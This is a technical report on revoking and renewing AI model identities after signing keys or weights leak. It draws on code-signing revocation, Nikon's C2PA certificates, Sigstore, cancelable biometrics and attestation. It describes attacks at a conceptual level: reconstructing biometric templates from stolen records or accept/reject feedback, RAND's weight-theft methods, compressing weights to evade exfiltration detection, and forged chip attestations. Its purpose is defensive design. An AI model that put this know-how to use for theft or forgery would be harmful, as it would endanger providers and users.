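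Zhao and colleagues also describe *ghost certificates*, which can no longer be revoked. An authority has to sign its revocation lists, usually with the key of the intermediate certificate that issued the certificates being revoked. When the intermediate certificate expires, the authority may have to destroy that key, and it can then no longer publish revocations that Windows will accept. Of 9,725 abused certificates that authorities had not revoked, 3,789 (39%) met the conditions for being ghost certificates. A model provider could have the same problem if it retires the key that signs its revocations while people still run its old models.

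Kim, Kwon and Dumitras copied signatures from other files onto five known ransomware programs. The signatures were invalid because the hashes didn't match, yet 34 antivirus products that had detected the unsigned programs failed to detect at least one of the altered copies. A model hub would make the same mistake if it labelled a model "signed" because a signature file was present, without checking that the signature was valid.

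### Nikon's camera certificates

Nikon had to choose hard revocation in 2025. On 27 August it introduced an authenticity service for its Z6III camera (Nikon, 2025). The camera signed each photograph under the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) standard so that others could check where the picture came from. In early September the photographer Adam Horshack showed that the camera's multiple-exposure function could bypass the authenticity check, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*.

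The camera had signed pictures it should not have signed, using its own key, which nobody had stolen. It would have signed them with a new key too. Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. Later that month it told registered users it would revoke all the certificates it had issued, as Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* reported. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* adds that owners could no longer use the credentials on their pictures, including authentic ones, as proof of origin.

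Hard revocation was probably right here, because a checker could not tell legitimate signatures from misused ones by their dates, and the service had run for only a few days before Nikon confirmed the fault. But revocation did not reach everyone, and heise online's *Photo news* reported that other websites for checking C2PA signatures still accepted the falsified images. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) makes the same point in its title.

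An AI provider in Nikon's position would have one advantage, because it could compare a model with a trusted copy and sign it again, while a photographer cannot retake last month's picture with a repaired camera.

### Stating when the key was compromised

Signatures on open-source software often have no timestamp. In the oss-security discussion of January 2026, Gutmann complained that developers act as if their signatures were timestamped automatically. Bachmeyer (2026) replied that every revocation should state the time of the last signature known to precede the compromise. A user's program would then accept signatures with earlier trusted timestamps, with a warning that the key was later compromised, and reject the rest. The owner would have to re-sign any genuine later releases with a new key.

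This is soft revocation with a cautious rule for choosing the date. If the owner is unsure when the theft happened, they move the date back to the last signature that is certainly safe. A date that is too early voids some genuine files, which the owner can repair, but one that is too late leaves malicious files valid on other people's computers.

The timestamp has to come from somebody other than the signer, since a thief with the key can put any date on a signature. Obenour (2026), also in the discussion, argued that the timestamping authority need only sign the signature, the public key and the names of the algorithms used. If the thief later substitutes another file, its hash will differ and the old signature will not match. A thief who has the signer's key would also need the authority's key to get around this.

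Bachmeyer proposes a weaker defense against rollback attacks: the owner should include the version number in what they sign, and installation programs should warn users before replacing a newer version with an older one. This works for updates, but someone downloading a model for the first time has no newer version to compare it with.

Most AI providers can re-sign everything more easily than Windows publishers can. A certificate authority that revokes a Windows publisher's certificate may void the signatures on thousands of programs, some from companies that no longer exist. A provider with 40 released models can check and re-sign all of them in a short time, so it can use hard revocation whenever it is unsure when the compromise happened. Getting the new signatures to users takes more work.

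### Sigstore's alternative

Sigstore avoids long-lived signing keys altogether. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends it as the default way to sign models, in these steps:

1. The signer logs in through an account with a company such as Google or GitHub. An automated training system can have an identity of its own.
2. The signer's program creates a new key pair. Sigstore issues a certificate that connects the public key with the account and lasts only minutes, long enough to sign one model.
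3. The program signs the manifest and enters the signature in a public log, which records the time.
4. The user's program checks that the account is the expected one and that the time in the log falls within the certificate's short lifetime.

A thief who finds the key a day later can't use it, because the log would record a time after the certificate expired. The log also supplies the trusted time that open-source signatures often lack. Somebody who controlled the log could falsify these times, so Sigstore relies on independent monitors to detect changes to old entries.

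With no lasting key to revoke, the user's own rules have to do the work. Sigstore summarises its advice as "revoke artifacts, not keys", an artifact being any signed file or collection of files. A user keeps a policy that lists which accounts may sign which models, and adds the hash of any model to be refused. Sigstore's *Don’t Panic*, a guide to handling a stolen account, illustrates this with a company that runs signed software packages:

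1. Remove the stolen account from the list of permitted signers, so that nothing signed only by that account can start.
2. Replace packages that are already running with ones known to be good.
3. Search the public log for everything the account has signed, and ask its owner which signatures are genuine.
4. Once the owner has recovered the account, permit it again and keep blocking the bad packages by their hashes.

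Blocking a model by its hash suits a validly signed model that turns out to be bad, because the user can still trust the provider. It also avoids the ghost-certificate problem, since a user can add a hash to a policy at any time without help from a certificate authority.

A stolen login account is harder to deal with, because the thief can log in as the provider and obtain a genuine certificate for a false model. Sigstore's *Threat Model* says the service does not handle this, and it recommends a second login factor, such as a hardware key, for every account that signs. The log does make the theft easier to detect than that of an ordinary key, which a thief can use to sign files in secret for years. Users' programs accept a Sigstore signature only if it is in the log, where the provider can find it. But the provider has to check the log. Sigstore offers a free program that watches it for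 a given account, and a provider that doesn't run the program could remain unaware of the theft until victims report it.

The guide's first step, removing the account from the policy, rejects everything the account ever signed, as hard revocation does. The guide warns that genuine packages signed only by that account may stop working. Since the log records when each signature was made, a user could instead keep accepting those from before the theft, but someone would again have to determine when the theft happened.

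The larger weakness is that some users never update their policy. The guide assumes a company with a single checkpoint that controls what may run on its machines, and *Don't Panic* acknowledges that this assumption lets it ignore long revocation lists and offline checks. A provider that publishes an open-weight model can't control the policies of people who download it. A script written in 2025 to accept models signed by a certain account will still accept a fake signed by that account in 2026, however widely the provider announces the theft. Certificates from an ordinary authority at least include the address where a program can check for revocations, though many programs don't check.

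Sigstore protects its own long-lived keys differently, distributing them through The Update Framework (TUF), a system for delivering software updates securely. If an attacker compromises one of these keys, TUF can mark it as compromised from a stated time, so that earlier signatures remain valid. TUF also lets users' programs detect when an attacker is withholding updates. The advice to "revoke artifacts, not keys" is therefore meant for people who sign with Sigstore, whose keys last minutes, since the service itself still has to be able to revoke its own keys.

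A provider could do the same for its users' policies by publishing a signed list of accepted accounts and blocked hashes that expires after, say, a week. A program that could not get a fresh list would refuse to install new models. This protects users who forget to update, but not those who choose not to use the list. It would also cause an outage if the provider failed to publish a new list on time.

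### The procedure missing from CoSAI's paper

CoSAI's paper gives good advice on preventing the theft of a signing key. It warns that thieves can use leaked keys to sign malicious models and recommends short-lived certificates. It also advises users to check a model after downloading it and again just before loading it. The second check gives a program another chance to detect that the provider has revoked a signature.

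The paper gives much less guidance on what to do after a key is stolen. It says that a user who catches a signer making a false claim can trust that signer less, but it does not say who should announce the theft, what the announcement should contain, from what date it should apply or how a program should receive it. Its three "maturity levels" go from basic signatures to detailed records of a model's training, but none requires a way to withdraw those signatures or records, so a company could reach the highest level without a plan for a stolen key.

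The code-signing studies and Sigstore's guide suggest the following order of work:

1. Stop signing, and remove the intruder from the signing machine or account.
2. List every signature made with the key or account, from the public log if there is one, and compare the list with the company's own release records.
3. Publish the hashes of the false models and ask model hubs to remove them.
4. Determine the last signature that certainly precedes the theft. If the evidence is poor, treat all signatures as suspect.
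5. Compare each genuine model with a copy the intruder could not have reached, then sign it again with a new key or account.
6. Revoke the old key from the date found in step 4, and tell users which key or account to accept from now on.
7. Try to verify a test file signed with the old key after that date, using the programs that customers use, and confirm that they reject it.

If users are already installing false models, revocation should come before the new signatures, even though genuine models will fail the check for a while. The comparison in step 5 is easy to neglect, but it matters because an intruder who could use the signing key may also have been able to change the weights. A provider that re-signs the altered files would be vouching for the intruder's version.

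If the key is safe and only the model is bad, the provider only needs to publish the model's hash, have hubs remove the model and offer a replacement.

### A proposal to sign every answer

Customers who use a model over the internet never receive its files, so a signature on the weights doesn't help them. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes that providers also sign each answer. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF and which lapses after six months unless its author renews it. The March version was valid until 2 October 2026, so anyone planning to rely on it should look for a newer one.

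Sharif's design has three tiers of keys:

| Key | Lifetime | What it signs |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's root key | Years | The model signing keys |
| Model signing key, one for each family of models | Months | Statements about the weights and about where a model is running |
| Inference signing key, one for each running deployment | Days to weeks | Each answer |

The signature on an answer covers hashes of the answer, the prompt and the weights, along with the model's name and the time. The customer's program downloads the provider's list of current public keys from a fixed web address, finds the right one and checks the signature. A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed this information, but not that those weights produced the answer. Proving that would require an attestation from the hardware.

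If a thief steals an inference signing key, the provider removes it from the list at once and publishes a signed notice at a second address. Customers must then reject everything signed with that key. This is simple and puts the revocation where customers' programs already look. But Sharif does not limit how long a program may keep an old copy of the list, and a program with a month-old copy will accept the thief's signatures. The steps for checking an answer also don't include checking the second address, so a program could follow them all and miss the notice.

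As in Fernandez's protocol, only routine rotation has a grace period. The recommended length here is 30 days, during which the old key stays on the list so that customers can still check recent answers. The provider then moves the old key from the list to an archive. After that, a customer's program can't distinguish a retired key from a stolen one, because neither is on the list.

The grace period also conflicts with Sharif's recommendation that programs accept an answer only if its timestamp is within 300 seconds of the check. If a customer checked an answer from the day before, it would fail this test even though the key was still on the list. The limit makes sense for live answers because it stops an attacker from reusing old ones, but records need a separate rule.

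The revocation notice does not have to state when the theft happened, so every revocation is a hard one, meaning it invalidates all the key's signatures, including those made before the theft. Suppose a bank keeps signed answers as evidence of the advice its model gave, and a thief copies the key on the 20th of the month. Once the key is revoked, the bank can no longer verify even its answers from the 1st to the 19th. Frequent rotation limits the loss to a few weeks of answers. To keep the genuine answers verifiable, the provider would need to add the time of compromise to the notice and have an outside authority timestamp the answers, because whoever holds the key sets the time in each signature. Sharif mentions outside timestamps as a protection against false times but does not include them in the checking procedure.

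The revocation rules cover only inference signing keys. Sharif gives no procedure for a stolen model signing key, which a thief could use for months to vouch for false weights or for their own deployment. The quick check of an answer relies on the key list from the provider's website and doesn't involve the upper tiers, so an intruder who controls the website could add a key and pass the check without stealing any of the provider's keys.

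Sharif acknowledges that a thief with the root key can forge the whole chain of statements. The draft makes theft less likely by requiring secure hardware and ceremonies that involve several people. But it has no plan for replacing the root key after a theft, and a thief could sign a replacement as convincingly as the provider. Sigstore reduces this risk by dividing its root among several keys, kept offline by people in different places and organisations. In the arrangement it describes, any change needs signatures from three of five keys, so a thief who steals one or two cannot sign anything alone, and the remaining holders can replace the stolen keys.

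## What cancelable biometrics show about replacing a permanent trait

A provider can replace a leaked signing key, but weights and behaviour are traits of the model itself. Biometrics researchers have worked for more than 20 years on the same problem of how to let people log in with a finger or an eye and still recover after a thief copies the records.

### Cancelling the record of a finger

A biometric system converts a measurement of a trait into a list of numbers called a *feature vector*. When a person enrols, the system stores this list, or something computed from it, as a *template*. At each login, it takes a new measurement and accepts the person if it matches the template closely enough. Two measurements of the same finger are almost never identical, because the finger lands on the sensor a little differently each time.

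If a thief copies the template, nobody can issue the person a new finger. According to ISO/IEC's international standard on protecting biometric records, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), the person can at most enrol another finger or eye, and soon runs out of them. In *Enhancing security and privacy in biometrics-based authentication systems*, Ratha, Connell and Bolle (2001) proposed a system that distorts each measurement in a repeatable way, stores only the distorted version and compares measurements in distorted form. After a theft, the operator deletes the stored record, called a *cancelable template*, and enrols the same finger again with a different distortion. Bolle, Connell and Ratha also patented the idea as *System and method for distorting a biometric for transactions*, and the patent has since expired.

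*A survey on biometric cryptosystems and cancelable biometrics* (Rathgeb and Uhl, 2011) divides the distortions into two families. The first discards information, so even someone who knows the distortion cannot fully undo it, but this usually makes recognition less accurate. The second, called *salting*, mixes the measurement with a secret. Salting can preserve accuracy, but a thief who learns the secret may be able to reverse it.

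The ISO/IEC standard defines three requirements for a protected template. Atighehchi, Ghammam and colleagues (2019), in *A Cryptanalysis of Two Cancelable Biometric Schemes based on Index-of-Max Hashing*, give formal tests that correspond closely to them:

| Requirement | Meaning | What the attacker gets | The scheme fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | The template reveals nothing about the original measurement | One template and its secret | The attacker reconstructs a close match to the original more often than a stranger's measurement would match it |
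| Unlinkability | Nobody can tell whether two templates come from the same person | Two templates and their secrets | The attacker guesses right clearly more than half the time |
| Renewability | One trait can yield many unlinkable templates that each recognise the person | The old template, the old secret and the new secret | The attacker gets past the new template more often than a stranger would |

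The attacker has the secret in all three tests because people lose smart cards and choose weak passwords. The standard defines *revocability* separately, as the ability to stop a particular record from working in future. A system can therefore revoke a record and still fail to renew it, if what the attacker learned from the old record also works against the new one.

### BioHashing and the stolen token

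BioHashing, a salting method from 2004, shows how a distortion can work. Each user has a *token*, here a secret random number on a smart card or USB stick.

1. The program expands the token into a set of random directions, all at right angles to each other.
2. It multiplies the feature vector by each direction, number by number, and adds up the results (the *dot product*).
3. It records 1 if the sum is above a threshold and 0 if it is not.
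4. At login it repeats these steps and counts how many bits differ from the stored code.

Suppose a finger has the features (3, 1) and the threshold is zero. Token A gives the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The dot products are 3 and 1, so the code is 11. Token B gives the directions (0, −1) and (1, 0). The dot products are −1 and 3, so the code is 01. The operator can cancel 11 and store 01 for the same finger. A small measurement error, such as reading the features as (2.8, 1.3), doesn't change either code.

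The inventors of BioHashing reported error rates of zero for faces, fingerprints and palmprints. Kong, Cheung and colleagues (2006), in *An Analysis of BioHashing and Its Variants*, reproduced this result with codes of 100 bits or more, using photographs of 50 people taken in two sessions 14 days apart. They deliberately used a simple face recognition method that could not have achieved zero errors alone.

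The original results came from the tokens, because each impostor used their own, and codes made with different tokens disagree on about half their bits regardless of the faces. When Kong and colleagues gave the impostors the victim's token, BioHashing did worse than comparing the face features directly, because projecting the features onto random directions discards useful information. They also pointed out that if nobody ever lost a token, the system could check only the token.

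Rathgeb and Uhl cite a later study of 180-bit fingerprint codes in which the *equal error rate* rose from 0% to 5.31% once impostors had the tokens. This is the error rate when a system is set to wrongly accept impostors and wrongly reject genuine users at the same rate, so about one impostor in 19 would get in.

The same dependence appears in *ChaRVoC* (May 2026), a voice scheme that hashes a key, combines the hash with a voice template by XOR and stores the result. XOR compares two strings of bits and writes 1 wherever they differ, and applying it twice with the same string restores the original. A thief with the record and the key can therefore recover the undistorted template by hashing the key and applying XOR. *ChaRVoC* offers a proof that nobody can work back from the template to the exact voice measurement, but the thief doesn't need that measurement. The operator will build the next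 record from practically the same template, so the thief needs only the new key to imitate that record too.

### Tying a replaceable key to a noisy measurement

Ordinary cryptography needs exactly the same key every time, which a finger cannot supply. *Fuzzy commitment*, which Juels and Wattenberg proposed in 1999, solves this with an error-correcting code. Take a two-bit key and a code that repeats every bit three times:

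| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a key and encode it | 10 → 111000 | The codeword |
| Measure the finger | | 101100 |
| Combine the two by XOR | 111000 with 101100 | 010100, which the system stores with a hash of the codeword |
| Measure again at login | One bit has changed | 101110 |
| Combine this with the stored string | 101110 with 010100 | 111010 |
| Take a majority vote in each group of three | 111, 010 → 111, 000 | 111000, which matches the hash, so the key is 10 |

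To renew the record, the operator picks another key, say 01, with the codeword 000111. The same finger then gives the stored string 101011. A *fuzzy extractor* is similar, but it derives a random key from the measurement instead of locking up a chosen one. It also stores public *helper data*, which lets a later measurement produce the same key.

Rathgeb and Uhl describe an early iris system that bound a 140-bit key to a 2,048-bit measurement. In tests on 700 images of 70 people, it rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine attempts and accepted no impostors. But the key's effective strength was only about 44 bits, because the bits of an iris measurement depend on each other. An attacker making a billion guesses a second could try all 2⁴⁴ possibilities in about five hours.

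Any key derived from a biometric trait has at most −log₂(FAR) bits of effective strength, where FAR is the rate at which the system accepts strangers. If the system accepts one stranger in 10,000, the key has at most about 13 bits of strength, however long it is, because an attacker can try 10,000 other people's fingerprints instead of guessing the key.

A leak of the key also does more damage here than it would in an ordinary system. Anyone with both the key and the stored string can recover the measurement by combining them (111000 with 010100 gives 101100). If the operator then changes the key, a thief who sees the renewed string, 101011, can combine it with the measurement to get the new codeword, 000111, and so work out the new key.

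### Combining several records

Each renewal creates another record of the same trait, and a thief who collects several may learn more than they could from any single one. In the fuzzy commitment example, combining the two stored strings, 010100 and 101011, gives 111111. The finger's data cancels out, leaving a valid codeword, since all three bits in each group agree. Two unrelated strings would produce a valid codeword only one time in 16, so the thief can link the records without knowing either key. Real measurements contain noise, so the result is only close to a codeword, but that can be enough to link them. Rathgeb and Uhl report that shuffling the bits differently for each record is one defence.

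Boyen was the first to describe this weakness in fuzzy extractors, and also designed *reusable* ones that stay secure when a person enrols several times. Anyone designing a renewable system should therefore check that its fuzzy extractor is reusable.

BioHashing leaks in a different way. A thief who has token A and the code 11 can tell that both features are positive, which places the feature vector somewhere in a 90-degree quarter of the plane. Suppose a third token has the directions (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71) and also gives the code 11. This second record shows that the first feature is larger than the second, which narrows the range to 45 degrees. Hundreds of bits narrow the range in the same way in hundreds of dimensions. *On the Risk of Cancelable Biometrics* (2019) uses BioHashing to argue that a template stolen from one system can help an attacker get into another that uses different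 random directions.

Index-of-Max hashing seemed to avoid this by storing only rankings. The program takes 300 groups of 16 random directions, finds the direction in each group that has the largest dot product with the fingerprint's feature vector, and stores that direction's number. *Ranking Based Locality Sensitive Hashing Enabled Cancelable Biometrics* (2017) introduced the scheme and claimed that recovering the fingerprint would be impractical even from combined records.

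Atighehchi and colleagues tested it on the inventors' own data, five samples from each of 100 people. Every stored number says that one direction beat 15 others, so a single record gives the attacker 4,500 inequalities. Standard software found a feature vector satisfying all of them within seconds, and the system accepted it every time. The attackers then renewed the victim's token and submitted the same invented vector with the new token:

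| Stolen records | Average agreement with the new template | Lowest agreement for any victim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.6% | 17.7% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 27.7% |
| 3 | 53.4% | 33% |
| 4 | 56% | 38% |

The published settings required only 1% or 6% agreement, so the renewed system would have accepted every forgery. Those thresholds look too lenient, because two unrelated fingers should agree on about 6% of entries (one in 16) by chance. A stricter system might have refused the weakest forgeries, but even 17.7% agreement is far above chance. Agreement also rose with each extra record, so each renewed record that a thief captured made the next renewal less safe.

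The attackers could also tell whether two records came from the same person 97% of the time under one version of the scheme and 83% of the time under another. They could not recover the exact feature vector, which would still have taken more than 2³⁰⁰⁰ steps. The scheme kept the original measurement secret but still failed at renewal, because a thief needs only something that the system will accept in place of the finger.

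### Recovering a face from yes and no

An attacker may not need to steal a record. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman reconstructed face templates using only the system's decisions to accept or reject (*How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*, October 2026). The feature vectors that a typical system accepts form a ball or a cone around the victim's own, so an attacker who can map the edge of that region can calculate its centre, which is the victim's vector.

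1. The attacker submits other people's faces until the system wrongly accepts one. If it accepts one stranger in 1,000, this takes about 1,000 attempts.
2. From that point, the attacker picks a random direction and a second point far enough away for the system to reject it.
3. The attacker tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the edge, and repeats this 20 times.
4. After finding about 512 edge points, one for each number in the feature vector, the attacker solves a set of equations for the centre.

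The attack takes about 11,000 queries and recovered between 97.6% and 100% of templates almost exactly, depending on the system. With an image generator that restricted the search to plausible faces, about 2,000 queries were enough. Encrypting the stored template makes no difference, because the attacker learns from the system's decisions. Issuing a new distortion doesn't help either, because the attacker now has the undistorted feature vector.

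The attack requires someone to feed feature vectors directly to the matching program, bypassing the camera, and to keep trying against the same account. Limiting attempts is therefore a real defence. At 20 queries a day, 2,000 would take 100 days.

### Two schemes from 2026

*From Classification to Consistent Templates* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores nothing an attacker could compare for similarity. The system uses, for example, 20 classifiers trained to recognise the same 200 enrolled people, with the people numbered in a different order for each classifier. A face then produces 20 numbers, one from each classifier. The system joins them, applies XOR with a random string and stores only a hash of the result. To reissue the template, the operator changes the string.

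The string is not secret, so Kong and colleagues' objection that such schemes depend on an unstolen token doesn't apply. Old and new records also look unrelated, scoring between 0.039 and 0.076 on a scale from 0 (unlinkable) to 1. However, that test compared hashes, which look random whatever their input. Song and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the trained classifiers. If such an attacker also had a photograph of the victim, they could compute the 20 numbers, apply each record's string and check both hashes. A match would link the records, and reissuing would not prevent this.

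The number of possible sequences also overstates the scheme's strength. With 200 people and 20 classifiers there are about 10⁴⁶ sequences (153 bits), too many to guess, but on one set of faces the system wrongly accepted about one comparison in 200,000, so by the rule for keys the face contributes about 18 bits. The impostors in that test were other enrolled people, and the system might wrongly accept strangers more or less often. It also rejected 8.6% of genuine attempts, because every classifier has to give the same answer each time. Song and colleagues say their security claims cover stolen records but not attacks on the classifiers.

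In *BlowLive*, Chekole, Halim and colleagues (2026) object that most renewable schemes change a key while the trait stays the same. Their system recognises people by their face and the sound of their blowing on a phone. After a compromise, the user enrols a new way of blowing. A fuzzy extractor turns the measurements into keys. A *liveness check* uses the Doppler effect, a shift in pitch caused by movement, to distinguish a person's breath from a recording. In tests with 50 people, the system recognised blowing with 99.56% accuracy, and the liveness check was right more than 99% of the time.

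This answers the objection about permanent traits better than a new distortion can, but only for half of the system, because the user still has the same face. It also requires people to invent a new way of blowing that differs enough from the old one and to repeat it reliably. A test of renewability would play the old pattern against the new enrolment, first with the old key and then with the new one.

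### How far a model resembles a finger

These studies are about people, and none compares people with AI models. Applying their results to models is an inference that holds better in some cases than in others.

A model's weights and behaviour resemble a biometric trait in that they are hard to change and a leaked copy stays useful. Behaviour is also noisy to measure, since a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. A behavioural test therefore needs a threshold, which brings the same trade-off between accepting impostors and rejecting the genuine model. The limit on key strength should apply as well. If one unrelated model in 1,000 passes the test, the test is only about as strong as a 10-bit key, however many questions it contains.

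Weights are easier to identify than fingerprints because a file has no measurement noise. A provider can compare exact copies by their hashes and needs no fuzzy extractor. A provider can also replace a model by training a new one, which a person can't do with a finger, but the old model will still work.

A stolen fingerprint template differs from stolen model weights in the way that matters most for recovery. The template is only a record of a finger, so the thief still has to turn it into something that a sensor or matching program will accept, and a liveness check can make that harder. Stolen weights are the model itself. Given the same inputs, settings and random numbers on equivalent hardware, the thief's copy produces the same answers as the provider's, so no question can show which is genuine. A liveness check can't distinguish them either, because both copies are equally "live". A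 relying party has to check something outside the weights, such as a signature from a key the thief doesn't have, or an attestation of where the model is running.

A cancelable template made by hashing a model's weights with a random string would not stop a thief who has the weights, unless the string were secret. After a leak, the provider could revoke the old hash, change the string, and publish a new hash that looks unrelated to the old one. But if the new string were public, the thief could combine it with the stolen weights and compute the new hash in minutes. Keeping the string secret would prevent this, but then the string alone would distinguish the provider from the thief, as the token did in BioHashing. The weights would still help against an impostor who has stolen the secret but runs another model.

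Unlinkability protects people from being tracked between services. An AI provider normally wants customers to know that the new identity succeeds the old one, so for most models the only part of unlinkability worth keeping is the requirement that old records not help anyone forge the next identity. An agent that acts for a private person may still need the protection from tracking.

### Tests for a renewable model identity

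Any proposal for a model identity that a provider can renew after a leak should pass the following tests, adapted from the biometric ones. In each test, the tester takes the role of the thief.

| Test | What the tester gets | The identity fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | The old credential | Relying parties still accept it |
| Old copy | The stolen weights, old records and old secrets, plus everything public about the new identity | The tester can pass as the official model |
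| Lost secret | The new secret, but not the weights | The tester can pass off a different model as the official one |
| Several generations | Everything public or leaked from several earlier identities | The collection makes the next identity easier to forge |
| Repeated questions | Thousands of yes-or-no answers from the service that checks identities | The answers reveal how to pass the check |
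| Genuine model | The official model on different hardware and after routine updates | Relying parties reject it too often |

The old-copy test is the hardest to pass. Once the weights have leaked, any identity that someone can compute from them and public information fails, however often the provider changes the formula. A new signing key passes if the provider created it on a machine the intruder never reached. An identity derived from a fixed root secret passes only if the secret did not leak.

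The lost-secret test, in which the tester is given the secret, shows whether a model's identity depends at all on the model itself. A signing key alone fails because its holder can sign the output of any model. A key combined with an attestation of the weights can pass, as long as the secret does not also let the tester forge the attestation.

The test with several generations matters most for identities based on behaviour. For instance, a provider that replaces exposed fingerprint pairs may be adding new secrets to a model whose older versions a thief can study. The tester should therefore receive at least two versions of the model. A limit of 10,000 repeated questions is a reasonable start, given what Rahimi and colleagues needed for faces, but nobody has established the right number for models.

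## What can be withdrawn after weights leak

A thief who has a model's full weights needs only two other things to run it, according to the research organisation RAND (2024). One is computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words), or under $5 for 750,000 words of output. The other is the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. The provider cannot switch off the stolen copy, and the thief can retrain it to remove its safety limits.

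Unless the intruder took more than the weights, the provider still controls its name, its servers, its signing keys, its connections to customers and its legal claims. A customer who goes to the provider's own address therefore still reaches the official service. The provider can also withdraw some of what helps a stolen copy to spread or to pass as official:

| What the provider can withdraw | Who has to act | What continues |
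|---|---|---|
| Copies on public websites | The host, after a takedown request | Copies that people have already downloaded or share directly |
| A false entry in a model or agent registry | The registry | The same service under another name |
| The key that decrypts stored weights | The provider | Any copy that somebody has already decrypted |
| The certificate of a server whose key also leaked | The certificate authority | Use of the weights at any other address |
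| The weights themselves | Nobody can | Every copy |

If nothing but the weights leaked, there is no reason to revoke the server's certificate, and revoking it could cut customers off from the one service they can trust.

Legal claims work best against someone the provider can name, such as a customer who broke a contract. They are weaker against anonymous users abroad. Many countries also have not settled whether copyright covers weights.

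### The Llama and Miqu leaks

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta began offering its Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights for public download. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but people were already passing the files directly to each other, which no single host could stop.

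In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face. The chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model.

Llama and Miqu both leaked through access their developers had given to outsiders, so changing the developers' own passwords would not have prevented either leak. People had less reason to use the leaked Llama after Meta released a better model, Llama 2, for general download in July 2023.

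### How thieves obtain weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights, which it sorted into nine groups. The last column below adds what an operator would need to check or replace after each kind of theft.

| Group | An example from RAND | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting software that nobody has updated | Rebuild the machine and replace the credentials on it |
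| Compromising credentials | Tricking an employee | Replace the credentials |
| Undermining access control | A flaw in the login system | Repair the system and reissue what it issued |
| Bypassing the main defences | Finding a less secure copy | Find all other copies |
| AI-specific attacks | Training a new model on the model's answers | Close the accounts involved |
| Unusual access to data or networks | A wiretap | Replace keys sent over that line |
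| Physical access | Planting a small device | Inspect or replace the hardware |
| Supply chain | A vendor with access | Replace the vendor's credentials |
| Human intelligence | A bribe | End that person's access |

Eight of the 38 attack methods in RAND's report were probably feasible only for the two most capable of its five classes of attacker. The most capable class covers well-funded state operations. The report focused on preventing theft, and planning for what to do after a theft was outside its scope.

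Some of RAND's assumptions have weakened since 2024. It expected theft of leading models to be easier to notice because they can run to terabytes. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) argues that a thief can compress the weights before sending them out. At 100 megabits per second, two terabytes take about 44 hours to send, but a tenth of that would take under four and a half. The paper also warns that a model's use of computing resources varies so much that a theft could pass as normal activity. One defence it suggests is to separate the servers that hold the weights from those that send images and sound to users, so that the servers with the weights need only a slow connection for text.

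No leading AI company appears to have reported the theft of a finished model's weights in late 2026. The closest case is the October breach at Fireworks, where the intruder accessed some customers' incomplete models.

### Telling the official service from a stolen copy

An exact copy gives the same answers as the original, so a customer needs evidence about the machine that is answering. *Remote attestation* can supply some of it. Certain processors run software in protected memory that the machine's operator cannot read, and they sign a report of what they loaded. *C8s* (2026), a design for running groups of such machines, combines reports from AMD or Intel processors with reports from NVIDIA's graphics chips (GPUs), which do most of a model's calculations. A model provider could use them like this:

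1. The provider publishes a signed list of the software and weight hashes it has approved.
2. When a server starts, its processor computes a hash of the software, called a *measurement*. The software then computes the hash of the weights and adds it to the record.
3. The customer's program connects and sends a new random number, which prevents the server from reusing an old report.
4. The processor signs a report with a key that belongs to the chip. The report covers both hashes, the random number and the public key the server is using for the connection. The GPU adds its own signed report.
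5. The customer's program checks the signatures against the chip makers' certificates, and checks that the makers have not revoked them.
6. It compares the hashes with the provider's list and sends the customer's prompt only if they match.

These steps detect a substitute model, but they may not detect a thief running the original. Attestation proves only what is running. A thief who has both the weights and the provider's software can load them on a genuine machine of the same type, and its chip will correctly report the approved hashes.

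The customer therefore also has to check who operates the machine. The provider can list the identities of its chips, or the customer's program can require that the connection key in step 4 match the provider's web certificate. The certificate alone would not show which model is running.

### Releasing the decryption key only to approved machines

A provider can store its weights in encrypted form and use attestation to decide which machines may decrypt them:

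1. The provider keeps the decryption key on a separate key server.
2. A new machine creates a key pair in protected memory and sends the key server an attestation report that includes the public key.
3. The key server checks the software measurement and confirms that the machine is on the provider's list.
4. It encrypts the decryption key with the machine's public key, so that only this machine can read it.
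5. The machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for models that run on customers' own devices. Each device receives a licence token containing the decryption key, encrypted for that device alone. Somebody who copies the weights to another device cannot decrypt them, even with a copy of the token, because the token names the original hardware. *Tessera* (2026) also ties the key to a particular application, so other programs on the same device cannot load the model.

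This arrangement changes what the provider can do after a theft:

| The thief has | What the provider can do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the encrypted file | Encrypt its own copy with a new key and destroy every copy of the old key | The stolen file stays unreadable |
| Only the decryption key | Encrypt the weights again and delete all files that the old key opens | The stolen key opens nothing |
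| Both, or weights copied from memory | Refuse to release keys for future versions | The thief keeps this version |

Destroying the key to an encrypted file is the closest a provider can come to revoking stolen weights. But the provider has to find and destroy every copy of the key, including those on running servers, in backups and on customers' devices, and it may be unable to delete the key from a device that is offline.

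*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes weights as protected the whole time they are in use, including in GPU memory. *CloakLM* (2026) warns that someone with physical access to the hardware may still be able to read them there. The protection is therefore stronger against a hosting company's software than against a person who can open the server, so a provider that rents machines needs to know who has physical access to them.

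### When a chip's own key leaks

All of this depends on the chip's signing key staying secret. Anyone who extracts it can sign a report claiming that any computer is running the approved software. The provider's key server might then send the decryption key to the thief, and customers might send their prompts to a fake service.

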